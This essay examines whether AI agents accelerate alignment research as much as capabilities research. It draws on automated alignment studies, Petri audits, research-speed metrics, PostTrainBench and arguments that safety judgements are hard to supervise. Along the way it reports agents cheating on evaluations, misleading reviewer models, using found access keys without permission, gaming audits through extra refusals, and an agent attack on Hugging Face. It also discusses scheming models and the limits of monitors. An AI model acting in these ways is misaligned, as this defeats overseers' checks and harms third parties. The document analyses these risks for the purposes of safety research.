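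The fixes also made the models worse at following detailed instructions, which the summaries play down. Anthropic's announcement says that the agents improved the models without degrading their capabilities. In the paper's appendix, however, this ability fell for all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. These methods passed the check because the tests were too small to detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues say that the check rules out a collapse in ability but does not show that ability is unchanged.

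### Agents against researchers

To compare the agents with humans, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people with at least a year in technical AI safety and a published paper on one of the failures. Each had up to eight hours to devise a training method, and they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The researchers implemented each idea and scored it the same way as the agents' methods. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 for a human researcher.

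At those rates, five agents working for the full 48 hours cost at most $960, less than the $1,200 for one person's eight hours, although the agents' $4 hourly rate excludes GPU costs. But the people had to submit their ideas without seeing any results, while each team of agents could test about 150 methods and keep the best. Chen and colleagues say this makes the agents' score too high, because the scores are noisy and the best of 150 is partly luck. They don't treat the result as a direct comparison between agents and people.

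On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the ability check, so the agents had little to beat. On the other four, the agents took an average of 8.6 hours to beat the human ideas. Anthropic's chart for deception shows 85% for the agents' best methods and 20% for the human ideas, but the 20% is the average of six proposals. Anthropic reports that the agents' best method on deception was only 20% better than the best human one. Both methods were based on training the model to answer under pressure as it does without pressure.

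The agents seem to have succeeded more through persistence than originality. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used versions of one published technique, in which the model trains on its own non-sycophantic answers. When Chen and colleagues added a filter that rejected unoriginal proposals, the agents produced more novel methods that scored at least as well on the benchmarks. In a separate test of behaviour, the novel method for power seeking was much safer than the ordinary one, but the novel method for sycophancy was worse.

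Starting from human ideas did not help either. Chen and colleagues ran 30 teams that each began from one human proposal and 30 that chose their own direction, and the two groups did about equally well. They conclude that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. This conclusion only applies to choosing a first idea, since every team had read the published human literature and worked towards benchmarks that people had selected.

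Later work suggests how much depends on that last condition. *Aligning Autoresearch*, published at the end of October 2026, studied how people direct AI research agents and reported that humans still played a pivotal role, especially in coming up with ideas. The agents in that study were creating benchmarks, which people had done in the August study. The two findings are fairly consistent, because agents can do without a human's first idea when they have a reliable score and 150 attempts, but deciding what to score is a different kind of task.

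### Automated audits

AI can also help measure how models behave. Benchmarks use fixed questions, so a model may do well on them and still misbehave in an unfamiliar situation. Chen and colleagues ran a more open test with Petri, a free tool in which one AI model audits another. The researcher describes a kind of bad behaviour, and an auditor model invents a situation that might provoke it and talks to the target model for several turns. A judge model then rates the worst thing the target did from 1 (safe) to 10. For jailbreaks, a clear refusal scores 1 and concrete help with something harmful scores 8 or more.

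The agents' results were weaker overall on this test than on the benchmarks. For deception, the best method closed 82% of the benchmark headroom but lowered the audit score only from 7.5 to 5.7, less than a third of the way to a perfect 1. A method from the middle of the rankings did just as well on the audit. For prompt injection, the audit score fell from 8.7 to 2.1, as large a gain as the benchmark result suggested. The same method of research thus fixed one failure thoroughly and another only partly, and the benchmark scores alone would not have revealed the difference.

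Agents can also work to improve a model's audit results instead of its benchmark scores. Chen and colleagues ran twelve agents for a week on a model with 32 billion parameters and another twelve on one with 72 billion, giving each agent eight GPUs. One audit of 548 conversations covered all ten failures they were trying to fix, while running several benchmarks for each failure would have taken 30 to 50 evaluations per attempt. The average score fell from 6.2 to 4.9 on the smaller model and from 6.5 to 4.3 on the larger one, and both models improved on all ten failures. The agents working on the larger model found their best method 80 hours before the week ended, and none of their next 112 attempts did better.

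These runs also show how an audit can mislead. The highest-scoring attempt on the smaller model had more than twice the winner's score, but it also made the model more likely to refuse harmless requests. Refusing more is the easiest way to look safe, so Chen and colleagues had added a check for it in advance, and 69 of the 73 attempts they rejected on that model failed this check. They also rejected models that produced gibberish or got better at noticing they were being tested, and a person had to think of each of these ways to cheat the audit before adding a check for it.

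Auditing can also help explain how an accident happened. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) describes how researchers later tried to make another model repeat the four steps of the incident. They built an audit system on Petri and gave it a general description of each behaviour, with little or no information about the original situation. The number of trials varied widely between steps. This was consistent with their earlier attempt to reproduce the incident by hand, in which the second step took far more work than the others. They concluded that computing power is key to this kind of testing. An agent can save a researcher the labour of looking for a rare behaviour, but the search still requires many trials in which the behaviour doesn't appear.

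### A Claude model aligns a stronger one

In the August trial with the most direct bearing on future AI, Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a copy saved partway through training. The checkpoint had received some initial alignment training, but not most of what Anthropic gives its released models. Sonnet 5 could write training examples but not change the training method, and it used a Petri audit of all ten failures to score its solutions. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full alignment training.

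That is a striking result for two and a half days of work and about 2,400 training examples. Anthropic called the solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure, but the comparison appears to count training examples, and the production procedure has to address far more than ten failures. Chen and colleagues warn that the finding does not directly apply to overall alignment. The 65% is also the best of more than fifty tries at the test Sonnet 5 was optimising for, and nobody checked whether the improvement would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

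The trial provides little evidence about supervising a far more capable model, because the agent was only slightly weaker than the model it was training. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, the agent, Sonnet 5, scores 156 and the model it trained, Opus 4.8, scores 158. It is also unclear why training data alone worked so well. In an experiment on sycophancy in a small model, agents that could write any data but had to use the standard training method closed 4.5% of the headroom, while agents that could also change the method closed 26%. A larger model may learn more from each example, or the checkpoint's earlier alignment training may explain much of the result.

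### Cheating, replication and speed

After each run, Chen and colleagues had an AI monitor search the agents' records, including their written reasoning, for cheating. It flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a better score by chance, and others had tried to get around the rules or mislead the reviewing model. None of the flagged attempts became a reported result.

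The true rate of cheating could be higher, since the monitor ran on Opus 4.8, the same model as most of the agents. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning, but adds that this might not be true of future models. *Aligning Autoresearch* introduces a test of whether agents can locate cheating in research, and finds that current agents are not good enough at it. Claude models also did the auditing and judging in the August study, so a shared blind spot could affect both the methods and the scores.

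Independent replication would help, and Anthropic has released the code for both studies, but no outside group seems to have published one by December 2026. The closest work is *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a November study of persuasion and deception among AI agents that reused the April research environment. It relied on stored scores because it examined how agents affect one another rather than the quality of their research. Its agents could influence one another only through the shared forum, by choosing which results to report and how to present them.

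When Chen and colleagues removed the forum from a run on sycophancy, the share of headroom closed fell from 23% to 17%, although they ran each version only once. The forum lets agents build on each other's work, but it could also let one agent steer the rest towards its own favourite idea or a false result.

Chen and colleagues also expect this kind of research to slow down as the failures get harder. Their agents could train a model in half an hour and soon get a score, so a team of five tried some 150 ideas in two days. Other failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days, and researchers may need many such runs to see them reliably. If testing each idea took three days, the same five agents would need about three months to try 150 of them. They worry that alignment may then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. Running more agents at once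 would take less time, but each would start with fewer of the others' results to build on.

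## What the same agents do for capabilities research

The agents in the two alignment studies searched the literature, wrote training code, ran it and kept whatever raised a score. Capabilities researchers do the same things with different scores, so a tool that speeds up alignment research should speed up capabilities research too. The timing condition depends on the size of that second speedup, *c*.

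Anthropic and OpenAI have published many figures on how AI helps their research, but few of them measure *c*. Most count output, such as lines of code or hours of agent work, and some measure how well an agent does one fixed task. The value of *c* depends on how much sooner a model of a given ability arrives, and there is little direct evidence on that. A team could write eight times as much code and run one kind of experiment in a tenth of the time, yet finish its next model only 20% sooner because it spends most of the year waiting for chips.

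### Code, agent hours and other output

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives the most detailed output figures. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The amount of code each engineer merged per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, then rose to eight times the 2024 level by the second quarter of 2026.

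Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures lines of code and not their quality. Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but they did not save four years of labor, because Anthropic would not have assigned anyone to the job. The company also reports that people now struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it, so human review limits the overall speedup, an example of Amdahl's law.

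In March 2026, Anthropic also polled 130 people from across its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's strongest model, as they would have without any AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which makes it a better measure than lines of code. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower, noting that many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question and citing research by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, on how developers can overestimate the help they get.

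In September 2026 Anthropic added an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs, described in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3 the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and that more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. None of it had reached AL5.

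The share of Anthropic's AI R&D work led by Claude rose very quickly, from under 1% to 26% in six months, but this measures who leads the work, not how quickly it gets done. Claude could lead a quarter of all tasks and save little time if those tasks were short, or a lot if they had been delaying everything else. Anthropic compiled the index from internal records such as Slack messages, and acknowledged that the field has no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risks, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

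OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays, each being eight hours of an agent running, for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked. The median researcher by agent use now consumed more than $600 of AI a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000.

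An hour of agent time may be worth much more or much less than an hour of a researcher's time, and OpenAI's own data give some reason to value it less. The company had an AI classifier estimate how long each task would have taken a person and whether the agent succeeded. More than half of the successes on tasks of four to eight hours over the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. Anthropic's figure looks better. In May 2026, Claude succeeded without needing correction in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended problems, up 50 percentage points in six months. But Claude itself judged whether the sessions had succeeded, and the two companies sorted their tasks differently, so the gap may be a poor measure of whose agents are better.

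OpenAI's researchers used agents more for every phase of research between January and August, especially for technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote. Fewer people came to some of the office hours where teams helped researchers fix their experiments, and one team stopped holding them. The number of experiments per person reached a record in August, though OpenAI's supply of computing power had also grown a lot, which would have allowed more experiments even without agents. The company claimed it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also warned that the overall pace of progress would probably not keep up with its metrics.

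### Tests with a fixed task

A fixed task lets researchers compare one model with the next, or an agent with a person. Anthropic gives every new model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible without breaking it. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

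The improvement over one year is large. Speeding up training code is a small-scale example of capabilities work, because faster code lets a developer train more for the same money. But Anthropic says in a footnote that 52 is not a real-world training speed-up, because the number depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was. Companies have already spent years optimising their production code, and code that runs at half its theoretical maximum speed can become at most twice as fast.

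Anthropic also tested whether Claude could choose the next step in an investigation. It collected 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. Opus 4.5 beat the researcher 51% of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. Because these were all moments when researchers had chosen badly, Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when they had chosen well. The models won only about 20% of the time there, so although the improvement between models is probably real, they were still much worse than researchers at their best.

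The best outside test is *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026). It covers post-training, the stage at which the August alignment agents also worked, but its agents had to raise a model's ability instead of fixing bad behaviour. Each agent got a base model, which has learned from text but can't yet follow instructions well, and one benchmark to improve it on. The agent had ten hours, one GPU and internet access, but no starter code or training data. It could use any method except training on the test questions or swapping in another model. Four base models and seven benchmarks made 28 combinations.

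In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach one of Google's small Gemma models to write Python functions. It found a public data set, wrote a filter to remove anything resembling the test questions, and started training on about 203,000 examples. That was far too many for the time limit, and the training timed out after nearly six hours. The agent then cut the data to 20,000 examples and fixed an error in loading the model, which scored 29% after training. The model had started at zero and finished at 37% after the agent trained it again on 30,000 examples. The whole attempt cost $4.62 in model use.

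The best agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2% across all the combinations, with harder benchmarks weighted more heavily. On the same measure, the untrained models scored 7.5% and the versions their developers released scored 51.1%. Agents improved quickly between generations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, had reached 9.9%, and Opus 4.5, from that November, had reached 17.1%. The Opus 4.6 agent's scores varied widely across the benchmarks.

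| Benchmark (average score, %) | Untrained model | Untrained model, shown examples | Best agent | Developer's own version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calling software functions | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| School mathematics | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| Writing code | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| Graduate-level science | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| Health advice | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| Creative writing | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
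| Competition mathematics | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |

The third column shows how much of the gain came from something simpler than research. Untrained models often fail because they don't answer in the right format, and a few worked examples in the prompt fix much of that. Untrained models with such examples averaged 18.1%. The agent's trained models did about as well as these, and sometimes worse, except on function calling, where they did far better.

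Agents did beat the developers' own versions in three cases. One brought a Gemma model to 89% on function calling, against 67% for Google's version, and another brought a Hugging Face model to 91%, against 84%. The third won narrowly in science, 33% to 31%. The developers had spent thousands of GPU hours, but they were building general-purpose assistants, while the agent only had to do well on one test. Rank and colleagues conclude that agents can beat human engineers on narrow targets with clear scores, and agents did well in alignment research under the same condition. Some agents also cheated by training on the test questions, downloading a finished model, or using access keys they had come across to generate data without permission.

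These scores are probably out of date, because Opus 4.8, which did most of the alignment work in August, is two versions newer than the best agent in the benchmark. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave Opus 4.8 a much less structured test, using research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result.

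Two papers are a very small sample, and the judges had already worked out their own answers to the questions, which could have made them harder to please. According to MINT's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), a review of recent studies, the researchers disclosed that they had publicly doubted that recursive self-improvement was imminent and that they knew of no unbiased way to run case studies like theirs. Even so, the result fits OpenAI's finding that its own staff hand over coding and running experiments but very little of the planning.

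Weco, a company that builds research agents, made a bolder claim in July 2026. According to MINT, it announced "the first experimental evidence of consistent recursive self-improvement". Its agent had spent eight days without supervision rebuilding its own harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. A better harness makes a model more useful without making the model itself stronger.

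### The missing comparison

The third step of the argument for a coding lead requires comparing the gains to safety work and capabilities work from the same agents in the same company. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published this comparison. Anthropic's poll pooled people from all its research teams, and its index gives one figure for all AI research. OpenAI sorted its agents' work into six phases, from deciding what to work on to communicating findings, but the "build" phase includes both building a test for deception and building a test for mathematics. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher, which is surely true, but it gives no figures for how much safety work its agents do. It also writes that "we cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace".

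The only public figures on the split between safety and capabilities research cover computing power. In one week in July 2026, safety work used about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic spent on AI research, and about 12% of the portion spent on research carried out by AI itself. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, which carries a Reuters report, adds that Anthropic classed work as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally, so the true safety shares are higher. How much higher depends on how much of the work overlapped in this way. The same kind of overlap makes it hard to say whether learning from human feedback was safety research at all.

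If safety work gets 12% of the computing power in AI-run research but only 6% overall, then a unit of computing power spent on safety is about twice as likely to go to AI-run research as one spent on capabilities. One explanation is that agents are more useful for safety work. Another is that capabilities research includes large training runs that people still direct, in which case the ratio reflects the size of those runs and doesn't measure speed. Both explanations would fit the hopeful case in which capabilities researchers mostly wait for chips, though data from one week at one company is weak evidence for it.

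The same figures are less encouraging about how developers use the gain. Even in AI-run research, Anthropic used about seven times as much computing power on capabilities and mixed work as on safety. The company fairly notes that computing power is an imperfect measure of effort because some safety research depends more on human expertise. A small team studying a model's internals, for example, may do important work with few chips. But if agents can supply much of the labour, computing power limits how many of them a safety team can run, so safety's share of computing power matters more as automation advances.

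*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, an AI policy paper on what to track as AI automates more AI research, warned early that existing data, mostly capability benchmarks, may not show whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety. It proposed measures such as how researchers divide their time and how much of a company's research spending goes to equipment instead of people. The companies have since begun to publish some figures of this kind, but without breaking them down by the purpose of the research.

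In practice, the companies treat safety and capabilities research as requiring the same skill. As evidence of AI building AI, Anthropic chose the April study of weak-to-strong supervision, an open-ended alignment project that Claude ran from start to finish. Anthropic argued that the same ability would drive AI development.

### The overall pace

If agents were making capabilities research several times as fast, models should be improving faster than before, and by some measures they are. Anthropic notes that the length of task AI systems can complete reliably has been doubling about every four months, compared with about every seven months earlier. But over the same years, AI companies bought far more chips, hired many more researchers and spent much more on data, and any of these could explain faster progress. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety report released with the model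 in September 2026, Anthropic reported finding no sustained doubling in the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI.

Testing for a doubling would miss a 50% acceleration, which would fit five years of progress into three years and four months. Acceleration is also hard to detect because researchers disagree about the starting speed. Estimates of progress in algorithms, the part of progress that doesn't come from bigger computers, range from about 1.5 times a year for one stage of training at small scale to about 10 times a year for the whole process.

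Surveys are a weak substitute. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic used a staff survey, separate from the March poll, to support its claim that Opus 4.6 automating research posed very little risk of catastrophe. METR reviewed that part of the report and found that the survey provided little evidence either way. It criticised the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions, and cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

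Anthropic's argument concerned whether a model could fully automate research, but METR objected more broadly that research could speed up a great deal before that. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* kept this criticism after taking into account the changes it expected Anthropic to make. The criticism applies directly to the coding argument, because *c* can be high enough to matter while people still make all the important decisions. The two surveys also show that a company can have reasons to give a low estimate of automation, which helps it argue that its models are safe, or a high one, which helps it sell them.

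METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November, after Anthropic had given METR a high level of access to its data. Anthropic did not restrict METR's highest-level conclusions about risk, but it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is reasonable, particularly for anyone worried about capabilities research, but the redactions prevent outsiders from checking the best evidence on the question. METR added that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure what to make of it.

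Economists have tried to estimate the effect from public data. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in staff or chips. In their model, researchers improve algorithmic efficiency, which is how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level. More efficient algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models help to improve the algorithms. Progress speeds up on its own if

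(gain in efficiency from research effort) × (gain in research effort from capability) × (gain in capability from efficiency) > 1

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Suppose that 10% more research effort eventually makes algorithms 8% more efficient, that models that are 10% more capable add 6% to research effort, and that algorithms that are 10% more efficient make models 10% more capable. The product is 0.8 × 0.6 × 1, or 0.48. Because this is below 1, progress slows over time unless the developer keeps adding people or chips.

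Cunningham and colleagues used Epoch AI's index of general capability, on which Sonnet 5 scores 156. They calculate that progress would become self-sustaining if each extra point on the index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since coding agents appeared. If these gains compound, a model ten points higher makes research about 2.4 times as productive, while self-sustaining progress would require about 4 times.

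On their estimate, the loop is not yet strong enough to run by itself, but they also find that it is getting stronger and do not rule out that it will cross the threshold soon. The estimate has the same weakness as the surveys, because it relies on reported gains for engineers. Even below the threshold, a 9% return per point speeds up capabilities research, so safety work could arrive too late without any runaway acceleration. Defenders of a coding lead therefore can't take much comfort from a loop that falls short of it.

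Several things could hold the loop back. AI may lack the judgement for some parts of research, which would leave people as the bottleneck, or high-quality data may run short. Computing power may be the largest constraint. According to one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for the final training of models. If each idea takes a fixed amount of computing power to test, agents that produce ten times as many ideas would leave most of the extra ones waiting to be tested. It is unclear whether good ideas can replace experiments, and the one attempt to measure this that they cite was inconclusive. No developer has published how much computing power it uses to run the research agents themselves.

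In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after early signs of dangerous hacking ability, and in the following week the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59%. Researchers quickly moved to other models, and the increased use of those models offset about 85% of the drop. They evidently had plenty of experiments waiting for chips, which suggests that computing power limited their work more than ideas or labour did. The episode also shows that when work is held up in one place, it soon moves to another, so restrictions on one model may not slow capabilities research overall.

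An acceleration could also be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up one part of model training until the other parts limit further gains, as in Amdahl's law. They expect the largest gains where results are easy to check, as in making a trained model run faster, and smaller gains in designing new kinds of model. They also separate narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which affect the wider economy, and show that narrow capabilities can accelerate without broad ones. For the timing condition, this means *c* could be lower than it looks from inside a laboratory if the abilities that make a system dangerous are broad.

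Anthropic's reply to such doubts is that AI rarely advances through sudden insight. It argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude is already good at this. Humans would then spend their time on the small share of work that involves choosing a direction, and each would steer far more research than before. The argument is plausible for work like the training-code test, but weaker for projects like those that Kirgis and colleagues tried, where agents did all the engineering and still produced results that experts would not accept. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, the report of an expert workshop in July 2025, described a similar split, with some observers expecting full automation and others seeing "a mundane extension of existing software tools". The second view, at least in its strongest form, has since become harder to hold because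 AI now leads a quarter of one company's research work.

Coding skill clearly helps capabilities research, but estimates of *c* range widely, and the higher *c* is, the more a coding lead has to speed up safety work. In the earlier example, safety work has to speed up 1.6 times as much as capabilities research to finish in time. If agents make capabilities progress only 20% faster, safety work needs an uplift of about 1.9. If they make it twice as fast, safety work needs 3.2. If they make it four times as fast, the median estimate in Anthropic's poll, safety work needs 6.4. The last case is probably too high, since the poll asked about output and chips limit how much output turns into progress. But even in the lowest case, the same agents would have to give safety work an uplift of at least about 1.9, and no developer has published a measurement of how much they speed up safety work.

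## Why alignment research may be harder to automate

Without measurements of how much agents speed up safety work, the debate relies largely on an argument about how agents learn. AI agents improve fastest at tasks where a person or a program can check the result, and capabilities research has many such tasks. If alignment research has fewer, a better coding agent will speed up capabilities research more than alignment research, and a coding lead will make the timing condition harder to meet.

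Checking results matters both when training a model and when using it for research. During training, developers let the model attempt a task many times and reinforce what it did in the successful attempts, so they need to know which attempts succeeded. Later, when the agent does research, it needs a score to choose between its own ideas. The agents in Anthropic's August study tried about 150 methods for each failure and kept the best, which required ranking them.

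Training can still go ahead without a reliable check, but the model then learns to satisfy an unreliable one. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith writes that even an AI with no hidden aims may play to the biases of the people who judge it, cheat on the test, or produce work that leaves the judges with no idea what to think.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, give the fullest version of the argument in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (May 2026). They call a task crisp if people can verify success and experts reliably agree on the right answer, as with proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, has no clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether an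 output is good. The terms come from Jan Leike. Most real tasks lie somewhere between crisp and fuzzy.

Fuzziness alone does little to make a task hard to automate. Nobody can define exactly what makes a picture show a bus, but almost anyone can recognise one, so people can give a model reliable feedback. The same is true of much ordinary writing, which models do well. Tasks are harder to automate when human judgement about them is systematically wrong. Bowkis and colleagues call these tasks hard to supervise. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the ether, though they had little evidence for it. A model trained on their approval would have learned to write persuasive papers about the ether.

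Physics recovered from its mistaken belief in the ether, a medium thought to carry light, because people kept testing the idea. Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905 led physicists to abandon it. Fields whose claims are harder to test, such as psychology, correct themselves less reliably. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment is in an even worse position, because the decisive test of whether an advanced AI is safe may be a disaster.

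### A benchmark score and a safety judgement

Suppose a company asks one agent to raise its next model's score on a math benchmark and asks another to judge whether that model, which is more capable than any before it, is safe to release.

| Step | Raising the score | Judging safety |
|---|---|---|
| Set the goal | More correct answers | No seriously harmful behaviour, even in situations nobody has tried |
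| Choose a measure | The benchmark | Substitutes, such as honesty tests or probes of the model's internals |
| Get a result | A new score within hours | Many results, some of which conflict |
| Interpret it | Compare two numbers | Decide how far each result applies after release |
| Discover a mistake | The score doesn't rise, or customers complain | The model does harm |
| Recover | Train the model again | Possibly too late |

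Benchmarks can mislead too. Some agents in PostTrainBench trained on the test questions, which raises a score without improving the model. But a company misled by such a score finds out once customers use the model, and loses some time and money.

The safety agent also gets plenty of feedback at first. It can write a test, see whether the code runs and count how often the model misbehaves. But it gets no feedback on whether the conclusion it draws from those counts is right. If it wrongly concludes that the model is safe, a human reviewer may catch the mistake, but the reviewer doesn't know whether the model is safe either. Otherwise, nothing corrects the mistake until the model does something harmful.

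The August study contains a small example of this gap. Agents with a single benchmark for prompt injection raised the score but barely fixed the failure, which the researchers discovered because they had a second benchmark. There may be no second benchmark for the behaviour of a model far more capable than any existing one.

### Feedback that is dangerous to get

*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026) attributes the gap to a trade-off between how direct feedback is and how safe it is. Griffin, who wrote the note for the institute's alignment team, says it mostly distils other people's ideas. He compares the trade-off to drug testing. Giving a new drug to patients shows directly whether it works, but a bad drug may kill them. Testing it in a petri dish is safe, but the result may not carry over to people. Every kind of research has to choose a point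 between these extremes, and some kinds have better options.

Capabilities research has good ones. Griffin imagines three ways to train an AI to make money:

1. Reward it for increasing the value of a pretend trading account.
2. Reward it for increasing the value of a real trading account.
3. Reward it for increasing the value of a company by any legal means.

Each method is a more direct measure of what the developer wants than the one before, but it also carries more financial and legal risk. The risk rises gradually, though, and even an irresponsible company that started with the third method could probably learn from a few attempts before getting into serious trouble.

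This also makes many fuzzy tasks in business and capabilities research easier to train for. It is hard to judge a document about company culture, but a company can eventually see whether it makes more money. A research idea is equally hard to judge in isolation, but eventually it either improves benchmark scores or doesn't. Griffin claims only that the feedback itself does no damage, not that automating capabilities research is safe, since it may produce a misaligned system.

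The direct way to test alignment would be to release a misaligned superintelligence, observe the catastrophe and adjust the training. Safe alternatives that rely on human evaluators are suspect, because the AI may learn only to produce work that looks good to them. Griffin thinks the main question is whether any alignment tasks have feedback that is both reasonably safe and reasonably direct. If none do, automated alignment research could fail to keep up even if people could have solved alignment given more time.

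People who disagree about this often disagree about how smoothly AI will improve. One reader replied to Griffin that progress has been fast but very continuous, and that more frequent releases have made the gaps between models smaller. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, tests on the last one are a good guide to the next. The record so far supports this reply, but smaller steps also mean more safety judgements to get right. If each generation needed one judgement with a 2% chance of being wrong without anyone noticing, and the mistakes were unrelated, the chance of at least one mistake in 20 generations would be about a third. Smaller steps reduce the overall risk only if the chance of a mistake at each step falls faster than the number of steps grows.

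The same reader pointed out that people also find alignment research difficult when they have nothing to measure. This is surely true, and it weakens any claim that humans would do the work better. It does less to support the coding argument, which depends on how much agents help with alignment compared with capabilities.

### The overall safety assessment

Bowkis and colleagues apply the argument to the plan of using each generation of agents to help align the next, up to superintelligence, with people handing over more of the work each time. Each round ends in what they call an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next generation is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). The estimated risk of scheming has to be low, and it has to be calibrated, so that about 1% of the models assigned a 1% risk are scheming. If the next generation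 will also do alignment research, the assessment has to cover whether people will be able to judge that research.

The plan can fail visibly if nobody finds a method for aligning the next generation, but then the developers know it has failed and can stop. The paper is about a less visible failure, in which the research looks convincing and the assessment shows little risk, but both are wrong. The argument assumes that the agents are not scheming, though they may still cheat on a test or claim to have finished work that they haven't. An AI that deliberately sabotaged the research would be a further danger.

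Two parts of the assessment seem especially hard to get right. The first is choosing what to measure. Researchers can't put an advanced AI in a position to do serious harm and watch, so they have to measure something else, such as how often it lies in tests or how a weaker model behaves after they deliberately make it misaligned. The second is judging how much they can learn about the advanced AI from these results.

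The other is combining the results. Ten reassuring studies are much stronger evidence than one if they are independent, but studies of the same model often share methods and assumptions, so they may all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the next model is scheming. It runs ten studies, each twice as likely to be reassuring if the model is not scheming as if it is, and all ten are reassuring. If the studies are independent, the chance that the model is scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, which has a 10% chance of being false. If it is false, a scheming model would look as reassuring as a harmless one. The chance of scheming is then about 9%, and a hundred more studies based on the same theory would hardly reduce it.

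In this example the developer knows about the shared theory and can allow for it. Bowkis and colleagues worry about connections that nobody has noticed and connections that change. For example, if a new model learned to influence its own training, every study that had assumed this was impossible would fail at the same time. A developer could avoid much of the problem by basing the assessment on a few key studies. But if an agent picks those studies, the developer has to trust its judgement.

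Engineers who write safety cases for aircraft or power stations also have to combine evidence that isn't independent, as do forecasters, though the engineers usually have a record of past accidents to learn from. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing their methods, including diagrams that map how the uncertainties depend on one another.

### Errors that people may not spot

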